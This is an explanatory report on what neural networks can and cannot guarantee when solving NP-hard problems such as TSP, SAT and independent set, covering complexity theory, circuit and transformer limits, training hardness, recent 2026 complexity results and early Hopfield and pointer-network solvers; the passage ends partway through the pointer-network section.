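# Neural networks and NP-hard problems: what learned solvers can do and what they cannot guarantee

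## What it means to solve an NP-hard problem reliably

NP-hard problems are computational problems for which nobody has found an algorithm that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They arise in delivery routing, scheduling, circuit-board drilling and many other planning tasks. Firms still need solutions, so they use methods that can be very slow on some inputs, or methods that find a good answer that may not be the best. Over roughly the past ten years, researchers have also tried neural networks, training them on many examples of a problem and then using them to produce solutions to new examples or to guide a conventional search. How reliable the results are depends on what "solve" means, and people use the word for several different guarantees.

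Three problems recur in this research. The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list once, given the distances between them. The maximum independent set problem (MIS) concerns a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some pairs. The task is to find the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two. If the vertices are people and the edges are friendships, this is the largest group in which no two people are friends. The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. An instance is one concrete case of a problem, such as a particular list of cities.

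### How fast the work grows

The obvious way to solve a TSP instance is to measure every tour and keep the shortest. Once the starting city is fixed, there are n − 1 choices for the second stop, n − 2 for the third and so on, which gives (n − 1)! orders. If distances are the same in both directions, this counts each tour twice, so there are (n − 1)!/2 distinct tours. That is 12 tours for 5 cities, 181,440 for 10 and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20. Womersley (2001), in *The Travelling Salesman Problem and Computational complexity*, calculated that a computer doing 10¹² operations a second could check every tour of 17 cities in an hour, but would need about 3 × 10⁵² seconds for 50. The universe is roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A machine a thousand times as fast would only raise the one-hour limit from 17 cities to 20. Brute force is also impractical for large instances of the other two problems, since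 a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments and a graph with n vertices has 2ⁿ sets of vertices.

Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, mainly distinguishes polynomial running times, which stay below some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³, from running times that outgrow every fixed power, such as 2ⁿ. William Cook (2017), in *In pursuit of the traveling salesman*, compares the two on a machine that does 10⁹ operations a second. For n = 50, n³ steps take about 0.0001 seconds and 2ⁿ steps take 13 days. For n = 100, they take 0.001 seconds and 40 trillion years. The distinction is a crude test of whether an algorithm is practical. Stephen Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, concedes that an algorithm that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is useless even for n = 10. He still defends the distinction as a good guide for problems that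 arise naturally.

An exact algorithm from 1962 solves the TSP in time proportional to n²2ⁿ, which is far faster than enumeration but still exponential. For 20 cities, it takes about 4 × 10⁸ steps, while enumeration has to check about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the best TSP algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ time. The post discusses an algorithm that OpenAI published in October 2026 for SAT formulas with a fixed maximum clause length. Its running time is, apart from a polynomial factor, 2 raised to a constant times n log log n/√(log n). This refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT (SAT with at most three literals per clause) needs time 2ᶜⁿ for some c > 0. The new exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, so the algorithm is still far from polynomial. It doesn't lead to a faster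 TSP algorithm, because translating a TSP instance into 3-SAT adds too many variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the SAT algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the search method that today's working SAT solvers use.

### P, NP and NP-hardness

P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm answers correctly in polynomial time, which means within nᵏ + k steps on every input of length n, for some fixed k. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a reasonably short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Formally, there is a polynomial-time check R and a fixed k such that the answer for an input w is "yes" exactly when some string y, no longer than |w|ᵏ, passes R(w, y). NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial".

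SAT fits the definition directly. Stephen Cook gives this 3-SAT instance, where ¬ means "not":

(P ∨ Q ∨ R) ∧ (¬P ∨ Q ∨ ¬R) ∧ (P ∨ ¬Q ∨ S) ∧ (¬P ∨ ¬R ∨ ¬S)

Setting P and Q to true and R and S to false gives every bracket at least one true literal (a variable or its negation). Finding that assignment might take a search, but checking it takes only one pass through the formula. The TSP and MIS are optimization problems, so to belong to NP they must be reworded as yes-or-no questions about whether there is a tour no longer than L or an independent set with at least k vertices. The certificate is then the tour or the set.

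Every problem in P is also in NP, since an algorithm that can work out the answer doesn't need a certificate. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. Proofs of hardness work by translating one problem into another, which is called a reduction. Laporte's *The traveling salesman problem* gives a very short reduction to the TSP from the Hamiltonian circuit problem, which asks whether a graph contains a round trip along its edges that visits each vertex once. That problem is NP-complete, meaning NP-hard and itself in NP. The reduction turns each of the n vertices into a city and sets the distance between two cities to 1 if an edge joins them and to a very large number otherwise. The shortest tour then has length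 exactly n if the graph has such a circuit and is far longer if it has none. A fast algorithm for the TSP would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian circuit problem quickly, and through it every problem in NP. Richard Karp, who demonstrated the technique in 1972, writes in *P Versus NP* that reductions have since linked thousands of problems in this way.

P versus NP remained open in early December 2026, so most claims that no fast algorithm exists for an NP-hard problem still carry the condition "if P ≠ NP". In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow backs P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is 96% confident that P ≠ NP. He had lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it by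 a point when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture in November.

### Checking an answer, and checking that nothing beats it

Anyone can check the length of a tour by adding up n distances, but the claim that no shorter tour exists concerns all (n − 1)!/2 tours, and the tour itself is no evidence for it. SAT has the same asymmetry. A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows of similarly short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas. Probably none exist, which is the conjecture that NP ≠ coNP, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable certificates. Stephen Cook notes that the conjecture is equivalent to saying that no formal proof system has short proofs for all tautologies, the formulas that are true under every assignment. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology,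 so if the conjecture holds, every proof system has some unsatisfiable formulas with only very long refutations.

William Cook recounts that in 1962 Procter & Gamble offered $10,000 for the shortest tour of 33 locations in the United States. Several entrants submitted the optimal tour, including the mathematicians Robert Karg and Gerald Thompson, who had used a hit-or-miss procedure. Nobody at the time knew for certain that it was optimal. Yet eight years earlier, George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson of the RAND Corporation had found a 12,345-mile tour of 49 cities and proved that no tour of those cities is shorter.

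The RAND team had a lower bound on the length of any tour. Womersley sets out a version of the idea. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if the tour goes from city i to city j and 0 otherwise. Any tour leaves each city once and enters each city once, which gives a set of equations. If the xᵢⱼ are also allowed to be fractions, minimising the total distance subject to those equations is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Its minimum cannot exceed the length of the best tour because every tour is still among the candidates. This first bound is often too low, since the minimum may involve fractions of journeys or several separate loops. Adding further conditions that all tours satisfy can raise it. Once the bound equals the length of a known tour, it is a certificate that the tour is optimal.

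This can take a very long time. According to *On the Solution of Traveling Salesman Problems* (1998), the method may take prohibitively long even on some reasonably small instances. *TSP Wiki*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, reports that the solver Concorde used about 15.7 years of processor time on a record computation for a circuit board with 33,810 points. Another record computation, for an instance with 85,900 points, took over 136 years of processor time, although confirming the length of the resulting tour takes only 85,900 additions.

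### Five things a solver may guarantee

For a mathematician, solving a TSP instance means finding a tour with a guarantee that none is shorter. A dispatcher may be happy with a tour a few per cent longer than the shortest one. Comparisons between solvers can involve five separate guarantees.

One sense of reliability is feasibility, meaning that whatever the solver returns obeys the rules of the problem. This is trivial for the plain TSP, where any ordering of the cities is a tour, but not when customers can only be visited during certain hours. The survey *Combinatorial Optimization and Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks* (Cappart, Chételat and colleagues) mentions a learned solver for that version which can return schedules violating the time windows, though it did so very rarely in its developers' experiments. In SAT, the whole problem is to find a feasible answer.

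A solver may also guarantee an answer within a stated ratio of the optimum, or supply a proof of optimality of the kind just described. A limit on running time bounds the number of steps for every instance, ideally by a polynomial. Users can always impose a limit by stopping the program, but they then lose any guarantee that needed the remaining time. Completeness means that the solver finds a solution whenever one exists, so if a complete SAT solver finishes without finding a satisfying assignment, the formula has none. Users learn very little when an incomplete solver fails to find one.

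If P ≠ NP, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem can give optimal answers in polynomial time on every instance. Exact solvers guarantee an optimal answer if they run to completion, but that can take more than polynomial time. Many of them use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and discards those that cannot contain a better solution than the best one found so far. Approximation algorithms run in polynomial time and may return a worse answer, with a proven limit on how much worse it can be. Heuristics often give good answers, but there is no proof that they always will.

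| Guarantee | Exact solver, run to the end | Approximation algorithm | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible answer | Yes | Yes | Depends on the design |
| Stated ratio to the optimum | Yes, exactly 1 | Yes | No |
| Proof of optimality | Yes | Not in general | No |
| Polynomial running time | None known for NP-hard problems | Yes | Usually, or the user stops it |
| Completeness | Yes | Yes, but only for problems where some feasible answer is easy to find | Not in general |

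Some users may not need to solve an NP-hard problem in full generality. The textbook chapter *Approximation Algorithms* points out that an exponential algorithm may be fast enough if the inputs are small, and that some special cases of hard problems can be solved in polynomial time.

### Ratios, gaps and averages

Approximation ratios and optimality gaps both describe solution quality, but only a ratio is a guarantee for every instance. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define an α-approximation algorithm as a polynomial-time algorithm whose solution is always worth at most α times the optimal value for minimisation problems, or at least α times that value for maximisation problems. The factor α is the approximation ratio. An optimality gap measures how far one particular solution is from the optimum. If the best tour is 100 km long and a solver returns one of 105 km, the gap is 5%. An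 algorithm with a proved ratio of 1.5 may have gaps of only a few per cent on every instance tested, but a heuristic with equally small gaps may have no approximation ratio.

When the optimum is unknown, as it often is, the meaning of a gap depends on what replaces the optimum in the calculation. If a lower bound of 98 km has been proved, the 105 km tour is at most about 7.1% longer than the optimum. If the replacement is only the best tour another program has found, a gap of zero means the two tours are equally long, and both could be far from optimal.

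The ratio is a worst-case guarantee, which means it holds for every instance. The MIT notes say that judging a method by its worst instance may be too pessimistic, but they use this standard because it gives a stronger guarantee. Average-case performance concerns typical instances, which are defined only once the distribution of instances is specified. Stephen Cook observes that even if P ≠ NP, every problem in NP might have a polynomial-time algorithm that works on "most" inputs, a possibility that led Leonid Levin to develop a theory of average-case hardness. Learned solvers usually have no theorem of that kind, only an average measured over a sample of test instances. Such an average can hide bad failures. A solver has a mean gap of 1% over 1,000 instances if every tour is 1% longer than optimal, but also if it finds the optimum 990 times and returns a tour twice as long as necessary in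 the other ten cases.

### What training adds

A neural network is a function made of many simple steps. Each step multiplies numbers by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The weights determine what the network computes. To train it, researchers draw instances from a random source, called the training distribution, and run the network on them. They score the outputs, for example by the length of the tour or by how far it departs from a known optimal tour, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score. They repeat this many times. When the score relies on known optimal solutions, someone first has to solve many hard instances, which Cappart and colleagues count among the main obstacles.

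Learned solvers for graph problems usually use a graph neural network (GNN), which keeps a list of numbers for each vertex and repeatedly updates it by combining the lists of neighbouring vertices. Cappart and colleagues trace the use of GNNs in graph optimisation to work from 2017, in which a GNN trained on instances from a single distribution picked vertices one at a time. Such training improves the average score on that distribution, but it does not test the network on instances that the distribution never produces or prove anything about them. A network that only outputs a solution is therefore a heuristic, unless its designers add a guarantee.

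Whether neural networks can solve NP-hard problems reliably is two questions. The first is whether some network could answer every instance correctly in a reasonable time. Testing cannot establish this, and the relevant theorems closely connect this question to P versus NP, since a trained network is an algorithm. The second is whether a network does well on the instances that someone actually has. A delivery firm whose rounds change little from week to week may care only about this second question, and it can answer it by measurement as long as future rounds resemble the ones it tested. The two answers can differ, and Fortnow allows in Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could be true while neural networks and SAT solvers work well on the problems people care about, and that P = NP could be true with an algorithm too slow to use.

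## What complexity theory allows a network to compute

Whether some network could correctly answer every instance of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time depends little on its design or training. A trained network is a long list of multiplications and additions, which a computer carries out with logic gates. Theorems about what a small collection of gates can do therefore also apply to small networks.

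### From a network to a circuit

A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates. Each gate computes one bit from input bits or the outputs of earlier gates, and the last gate outputs the answer. The circuit's size is its number of gates. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so it handles inputs of only one length.

Take a network that answers a yes-or-no question about inputs of n bits, for example whether a graph has an independent set of at least k vertices. It has W weights, stores each weight and each intermediate value in p bits, and runs for t steps, where a step is one layer or one round of updates. Suppose W, p and t all stay below some fixed power of n. The network then turns into a circuit like this:

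1. The weights no longer change after training, so their bits become constants in the circuit.
2. Multiplying a p-bit weight by a p-bit value, with the method taught in school, takes roughly 6p² gates.
3. Adding the product to a neuron's running total takes about 10p more.
4. The neuron then applies its non-linear function to the total. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which takes about one gate per bit. Smooth functions such as the exponential need more gates, but still only polynomially many in p.
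5. The circuit for one step feeds its outputs into the circuit for the next, t times over.

For a network with W weights, p-bit numbers and t steps, the circuit has about 6p²Wt gates in total. This is polynomial in the input size n because p, W and t are. With a million weights, 16-bit numbers and 100 steps, the total is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ gates. A GNN applies the same weights at every vertex and edge, which multiplies the count by at most the size of the graph. If the network outputs a tour instead of a yes or no, a small extra circuit adds up the distances and compares the sum with the limit L.

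The bound on p matters because a network that started from 2 and squared its number at every step without rounding would reach 2 raised to the power 2ᵗ after t steps, and storing that number takes about 2ᵗ bits. Real hardware rounds, usually to 32 bits or fewer.

### A separate network for each input length

P/poly is the class of yes/no problems that small circuits can solve. A problem belongs to it if, for some fixed k, there is a circuit for each input length n that has at most nᵏ + k gates and answers every input of that length correctly. Suppose a polynomial-size network for each n solved an NP-hard problem without error. Each network could be converted into a polynomial-size circuit, and every problem in NP can be translated into the NP-hard one in polynomial time, so all of NP would lie inside P/poly.

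Every problem in P is in P/poly, since a polynomial-time algorithm becomes a polynomial-size circuit once the input length is fixed. The converse is false, because P/poly also contains undecidable problems. In one example, all computer programs are numbered, and the answer for any input of length n is "yes" if program n eventually halts and "no" otherwise. The correct circuit for each length outputs a constant. No algorithm can determine this constant for every n, but the problem is in P/poly because the definition requires only that the circuits exist.

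This is why P ≠ NP alone does not exclude such networks. If P ≠ NP, no single polynomial-time algorithm handles inputs of all lengths, but a perfect set of weights could still exist for each n, even if nobody could find it in a reasonable time.

The main evidence against that possibility is a theorem that Karp and Richard Lipton published in *Some connections between nonuniform and uniform complexity classes* (1980). It concerns the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that starts with P and NP. An NP question is whether something exists, such as a satisfying assignment. A question one level up is whether some variables have a setting such that, for every setting of the others, the formula is true. Each further switch between "there is" and "for every" adds a level, and most complexity theorists expect every level to contain problems that the one below does not. Karp and Lipton proved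 that if NP is inside P/poly, the hierarchy collapses to its second level.

The proof starts with a question of the form "for every x, is there a y that makes the formula φ(x, y) true?" If small circuits can decide SAT, small circuits can also find satisfying assignments, by fixing the variables one at a time and testing after each choice whether the rest of the formula is still satisfiable. The question then has the same answer as "is there a small circuit C such that, for every x, φ(x, C(x)) is true?" If the original answer is yes, the circuit that finds assignments can serve as C. If it is no, some x has no suitable y, so no circuit can produce one. The new question puts "there is" before "for every", so the two orders are interchangeable at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and further switches between "there is" and "for every" add no power.

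Many learned solvers make random choices, for example by sampling a thousand tours and keeping the best, but randomness does not get around the limit. Leonard Adleman showed in *Two theorems on random polynomial time* (1978) that polynomial-size circuits do not need it. Repeating a randomised procedure for a yes/no problem enough times and taking the majority answer reduces its error probability to below 2⁻ⁿ. There are only 2ⁿ inputs of length n, so at least one string of random bits gives the right answer on all of them, and the circuit can contain that string as a constant.

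Unlimited precision does not help much either. In *Analog computation via neural networks*, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag (1994) studied recurrent networks whose weights can be any real numbers, even those with infinitely many digits. In polynomial time, these networks solve exactly the problems in P/poly, because only polynomially many digits of each weight can affect the result in that time.

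For most learned solvers, the simpler assumption P ≠ NP is enough. A GNN normally applies one set of weights to graphs of every size, so running it is an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm, and if it solved MIS on all graphs, then P = NP. The same holds for training a new network for each size, provided that training takes polynomial time, because training and then running the network is also a polynomial-time procedure. Training usually involves random choices, so the exact assumption in that case is that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems. P/poly matters when the weights come from a very long computation or were found by luck.

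### Networks that run until they settle

In *On the power of neural networks for solving hard problems*, Jehoshua Bruck and Joseph Goodman (1990) proved that if polynomial-size Hopfield networks can solve an NP-hard problem, even with unlimited running time, then NP = coNP. In these networks, neurons with symmetric connections switch on or off one at a time until none would change any more. The user encodes the instance in the weights and reads the answer from the final, stable state.

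If a polynomial-time procedure builds the network from the instance, and every stable state gives the correct answer, then a stable state is a certificate for that answer. Anyone given the state can rebuild the network, check that no neuron would change, and read off the answer. This works for "no" answers as well as "yes" answers, so "no" answers to an NP-complete problem would also have short, quickly checkable proofs. The argument holds even if the network takes exponential time to settle.

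Bruck and Goodman extended this to approximate answers for the TSP. Suppose every stable state gives a tour at most r times as long as the shortest. The Hamiltonian circuit problem on a graph with n vertices can be reduced to the TSP by giving the graph's edges length 1 and setting all other distances above rn. If the graph has a circuit, the shortest tour has length n, so the network must return a tour no longer than rn, which can use only edges of the graph. If the graph has no circuit, every tour is longer than rn. The length of the network's tour therefore shows whether the graph has a circuit. This construction requires direct journeys far longer than detours, so the result does not cover ordinary road distances. In *Finding approximate solutions to NP-hard problems by neural networks is hard*, Xin Yao (1992) proved similar results for guaranteed approximations to some other NP-hard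 problems.

Both results require every stable state to be correct, or within the guaranteed approximation ratio, so they don't cover a network that settles into a good state only most of the time.

### One pass of a transformer, and many

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. The number of layers stays the same however long the input is, and this limits what a single pass can compute much more tightly than polynomial size does.

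William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a single transformer pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the number of bits per value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve in a constant number of layers, using gates that take any number of inputs and test whether enough of them are 1. Such gates can add or multiply many numbers in a few layers, which is essentially all that a transformer layer does. TC⁰ lies inside P and is probably much smaller. If some problems in P need more than logarithmic memory, as most researchers believe, their theorem implies that a single pass cannot even solve systems of linear equations in general. If a single pass could solve an NP-hard problem at every input length, all of NP would be in TC⁰, which is a far stronger result than P =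 NP.

Language models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the network can use all the earlier tokens when it produces each new one. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows how much computational power these steps add. A logarithmic number of steps adds very little. With a number of steps proportional to the input length, transformers can recognise every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check. With polynomially many steps and a small change to how the layers normalise their values, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

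Given the right weights, a transformer that reasons for long enough can run any polynomial-time algorithm, but it cannot solve problems outside P in polynomially many steps. If P ≠ NP, it will give a wrong answer or run out of steps on some instances of every NP-hard problem.

### What these theorems leave open

All these limits describe how polynomial-size networks behave as n grows without bound. A network of exponential size can solve anything that an exponential-time algorithm can. For instance, the exact TSP algorithm from 1962 consists of additions and comparisons, and a ReLU network can perform both, because the smaller of a and b equals a − max(0, a − b). A network built this way with a few billion neurons could return the length of the shortest tour for any 20 cities without training. For 50 cities, the same construction needs about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps.

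A solver that is allowed exponential time can also be exact. A small network can guide its search, as long as the search can continue until it has covered every case.

The 20-city network also shows that the theorems imply nothing about any single input size. A firm that never plans more than 20 stops does not need a method that works for all n. The theorems also do not apply to a restricted set of instances if that set is easy. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) gives a standard example, 2-SAT, where no clause has more than two literals. 2-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, though 3-SAT is NP-complete. A network trained on instances with such hidden structure could be right every time.

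If NP is not inside P/poly, then for every k, a polynomial-size network for SAT gives more than nᵏ + k wrong answers at infinitely many input lengths n. If it made at most nᵏ + k mistakes at every length, its designer could add a table of those inputs with their correct answers, and the result would be a polynomial-size network that makes no mistakes. The errors could still be a tiny fraction of all inputs. A trillion errors among the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs of length 100 are about one in 10¹⁸, and a test on randomly drawn inputs would almost certainly miss them all.

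### Finding the weights

Finding good weights for a network, even when they exist, is itself an NP-hard problem in the worst case. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved an early version of this result in *Training a 3-node neural network is NP-complete* (1988). Their network has n inputs and three neurons, each of which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Deciding whether any weights make this network agree with a given list of examples is NP-complete.

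Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, determined the exact difficulty of a more general version. Given a network layout, a set of training examples and a threshold, the problem is to decide whether some real-valued weights bring the total error down to the threshold. This is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. For example, the system x² + y² − 6x − 4y + 13 = 0, with the condition that x > 4 or y > 1, has the solution x = 3, y = 2. Complexity theorists call the class of such problems ∃ℝ. It contains NP and is probably larger, since a solution may involve irrational numbers that cannot be written exactly in a short certificate.

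The result holds even for a network with one hidden layer and no non-linear function. A signal passing through two layers is multiplied by two weights, so requiring zero error gives polynomial equations in the weights. The proof uses small subnetworks to force relations such as x + y = z and x · y = 1, which can be combined into any polynomial system.

Training a network is still hard when its weights must come from a finite list, as they do when engineers compress a network to save memory. Doron-Arad (2024), in *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely*, showed that this problem is NP-hard even with a single one-number training example, one hidden layer and no non-linear function. The same case is trivial when the weights can take any value.

 

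These worst-case results explain rather little about training in practice, for reasons the researchers themselves give. Abrahamsen and colleagues chose a layout that is especially hard to train, whereas engineers choose layouts that train well. They also required the exact minimum error and exact arithmetic, and they do not know whether coming close to the minimum is hard too. They present their result as an indication of practical difficulty, "but not as an ultimate truth". Doron-Arad notes that a network with more hidden neurons than training examples can always fit them if its weights are unrestricted. Fitting the examples is useful only if it helps a learned solver do well on instances it has not seen.

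### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

One of Doron-Arad's theorems uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to derive a lower bound on how training time grows with network width. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH in October 2026, so the bound now needs another proof, though it may still be true. The theorem about a single training example assumes only P ≠ NP and is unaffected, as are the limits that follow from Karp–Lipton and Bruck–Goodman.

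OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a formula is satisfiable and also counts the satisfying assignments. The exponent in its running time is at most a constant times n log log n/√(log n). Popular AI (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the version checked by the proof assistant Lean has (log log n)² in place of log log n. This version is slightly slower but also refutes ETH.

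The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts solutions, and it runs in time 2 raised to a quantity that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) derives an exponent of the same form as OpenAI's. In *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) give a slightly better exponent, n/√(log n), for formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to n. Simpler proofs soon followed, including an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that John D. Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

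The savings appear very slowly as n grows. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent for a million variables would be about 0.97n, barely below the exponent of n for trying all 2ⁿ assignments. An algorithm from 1985 already solves 3-SAT in about 1.618ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.69n), and the new exponent would drop below 0.69n only at around 2⁸⁶ variables.

The real thresholds are far higher. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked through the algorithm's parameter settings and found that it is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* estimates that no algorithm of the same type as Anthropic's gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

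In principle, the refutation changes what networks can do. Unrolling one of these algorithms gives networks that solve 3-SAT exactly, with size growing more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for every c > 0, which ETH was widely taken to exclude. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), independent set also has a subexponential algorithm. Problems whose solutions must be connected do not obviously benefit, because the natural translation into a formula uses about n log n variables. The TSP has the same obstacle because a tour of n cities takes about n log n bits to write down, and with that many variables the new exponent is larger than n.

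### VP ≠ VNP, and what is left of P versus NP

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which had been open since the 1970s. It concerns two functions of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both functions add up products that take one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. The minus signs allow cancellations that make the determinant easy to compute, whereas computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

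The new theorem is about algebraic circuits, whose gates can only add and multiply numbers. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic proved that such a circuit for the permanent of an n × n table needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) gates, where c is a constant. This bound grows only slightly faster than any polynomial. If c were 1, the bound for n = 1,000 would be about 3 million gates, whereas the best known method takes roughly 2ⁿ. Aaronson reports that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

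A network whose neurons only add, multiply or square is an algebraic circuit, so the theorem rules out polynomial-size networks of that kind that compute the permanent. It does not rule out ordinary networks, because ReLU compares a number with zero, which algebraic gates cannot do, and Boolean circuits can work on the individual bits of a number. As an example of the difference between the two settings, Fortnow notes that deciding whether even a very shallow Boolean circuit ever outputs "true" is NP-complete, while trying random inputs is enough to find out whether an algebraic circuit in VP computes anything other than zero. VP ≠ VNP does not imply even its Boolean counterpart, which concerns counting problems and circuits of small depth and would be weaker than a proof that NP lies outside P/poly.

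P versus NP is still open, and experts disagree about how long it will stay so. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow judged that none of the 372 open problems OpenAI had just solved, including the Unique Games Conjecture, brought an answer closer. One reason, according to his December post on the same blog, is that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show that every efficient algorithm, including a neural network with any possible set of weights, fails on some hard problem, and nobody really understands why neural networks are as powerful as they are. A commenter replied that the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres must once have looked just as hopeless, since its proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. Aaronson will not guess whether a proof is a day or more than a year away.

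## Networks that output a solution directly

The most direct way to use a neural network on an NP-hard problem is to give it an instance and read a solution from its output. If P ≠ NP, any such network that runs in polynomial time fails on some instances, but the kind of failure depends on the design. On the traveling salesman problem, for example, some networks return a tour that is longer than the shortest one, and others return an output that is not a valid tour.

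### Minimising an energy function

In the best-known early attempt, *"Neural" Computation of Decisions in Optimization Problems*, Hopfield and Tank (1985) built a TSP network that needed no training. It has n² neurons, one for each pairing of a city with a position in the tour. The output v(x, i) should end at 1 if city x is the i-th stop and at 0 otherwise, so a valid tour is an n × n table with exactly one 1 in each row and column.

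The outputs start between 0 and 1 and drift in whatever direction lowers a quantity called the energy, which is the sum of four terms:

- (A/2) Σ v(x, i) · v(x, j), over all cities x and positions i ≠ j. With outputs of 0 and 1, this is zero only if no city holds two positions.
- (B/2) Σ v(x, i) · v(y, i), over all positions i and cities x ≠ y. This is zero only if no position holds two cities.
- (C/2) (Σ v(x, i) − n)², which is zero only if the outputs add up to n.
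- (D/2) Σ d(x, y) · v(x, i) · (v(y, i+1) + v(y, i−1)), over all cities x ≠ y and positions i, where d(x, y) is the distance. For a valid tour, this equals D times the tour's length.

The connection weights encode the distances, so each new instance needs new weights and the network learns nothing from one instance to the next. In a simulation, the distance term for each neuron is a sum over n cities, so one update of all n² neurons takes about n³ operations. The starting values also need a little random noise, because the table can represent any tour in 2n ways (n starting cities and two directions) and an even start gives the network no way to settle on one of them.

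On ten random cities, 16 of their 20 runs ended in valid tours, and about half the runs found one of the two shortest of the 181,440 possible tours. With 30 cities, finding good values for A, B, C and D became harder. A 30-city tour they present as typical of their best method had length 5.07, 19% longer than the tour of length 4.26 from a conventional heuristic.

Wilson and Pawley (1988), in *On the stability of the Travelling Salesman Problem algorithm*, could not reproduce Hopfield and Tank's ten-city result. Smith, in *Neural Networks for Combinatorial Optimization*, recounts that they began with 64 cities and found no parameters that gave even one valid tour. They then tried Hopfield and Tank's ten cities and parameters. Of 100 runs, 15 ended in valid tours, 45 froze in invalid states and 40 had not settled after 1,000 iterations. The valid tours were only slightly shorter than random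 ones. With ten randomly placed cities, 8% of runs gave a valid tour. Hopfield and Tank had left out some details of their simulation, which may explain part of the difference. But Kahng, in *Traveling Salesman Heuristics and Embedding Dimension in the Hopfield Model*, also got invalid output in about 85% of attempts on random ten-city instances.

The four terms conflict. A large D favours short tours but allows invalid ones, while a small D gives valid tours that are long. Kahng's experiments confirmed an earlier finding that D must shrink towards zero relative to C as n grows for every tour to be valid, and with D = 0 the tours are random. Some modifications worked better, including one of Kahng's variants, which more strongly favours placing nearby cities next to each other in the tour and succeeded on almost 92% of its inputs. According to Smith, later researchers could essentially guarantee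 valid tours by merging all the constraints into a single term, although the network could still settle on a long one.

### Building a tour one city at a time

Interest revived when researchers trained networks on many instances in advance. Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, used a million solved examples. Their network reads the coordinates of the cities one after another and computes a vector eⱼ for each city j. It then produces the tour step by step. At step i, a second part of the network, with an internal state dᵢ, gives each city the score

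uⱼ = v · tanh(W₁eⱼ + W₂dᵢ)

where v, W₁ and W₂ are trained weights. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scoring n cities at each of n steps takes about n² operations. Training raises the probability of the next city in the known tour.

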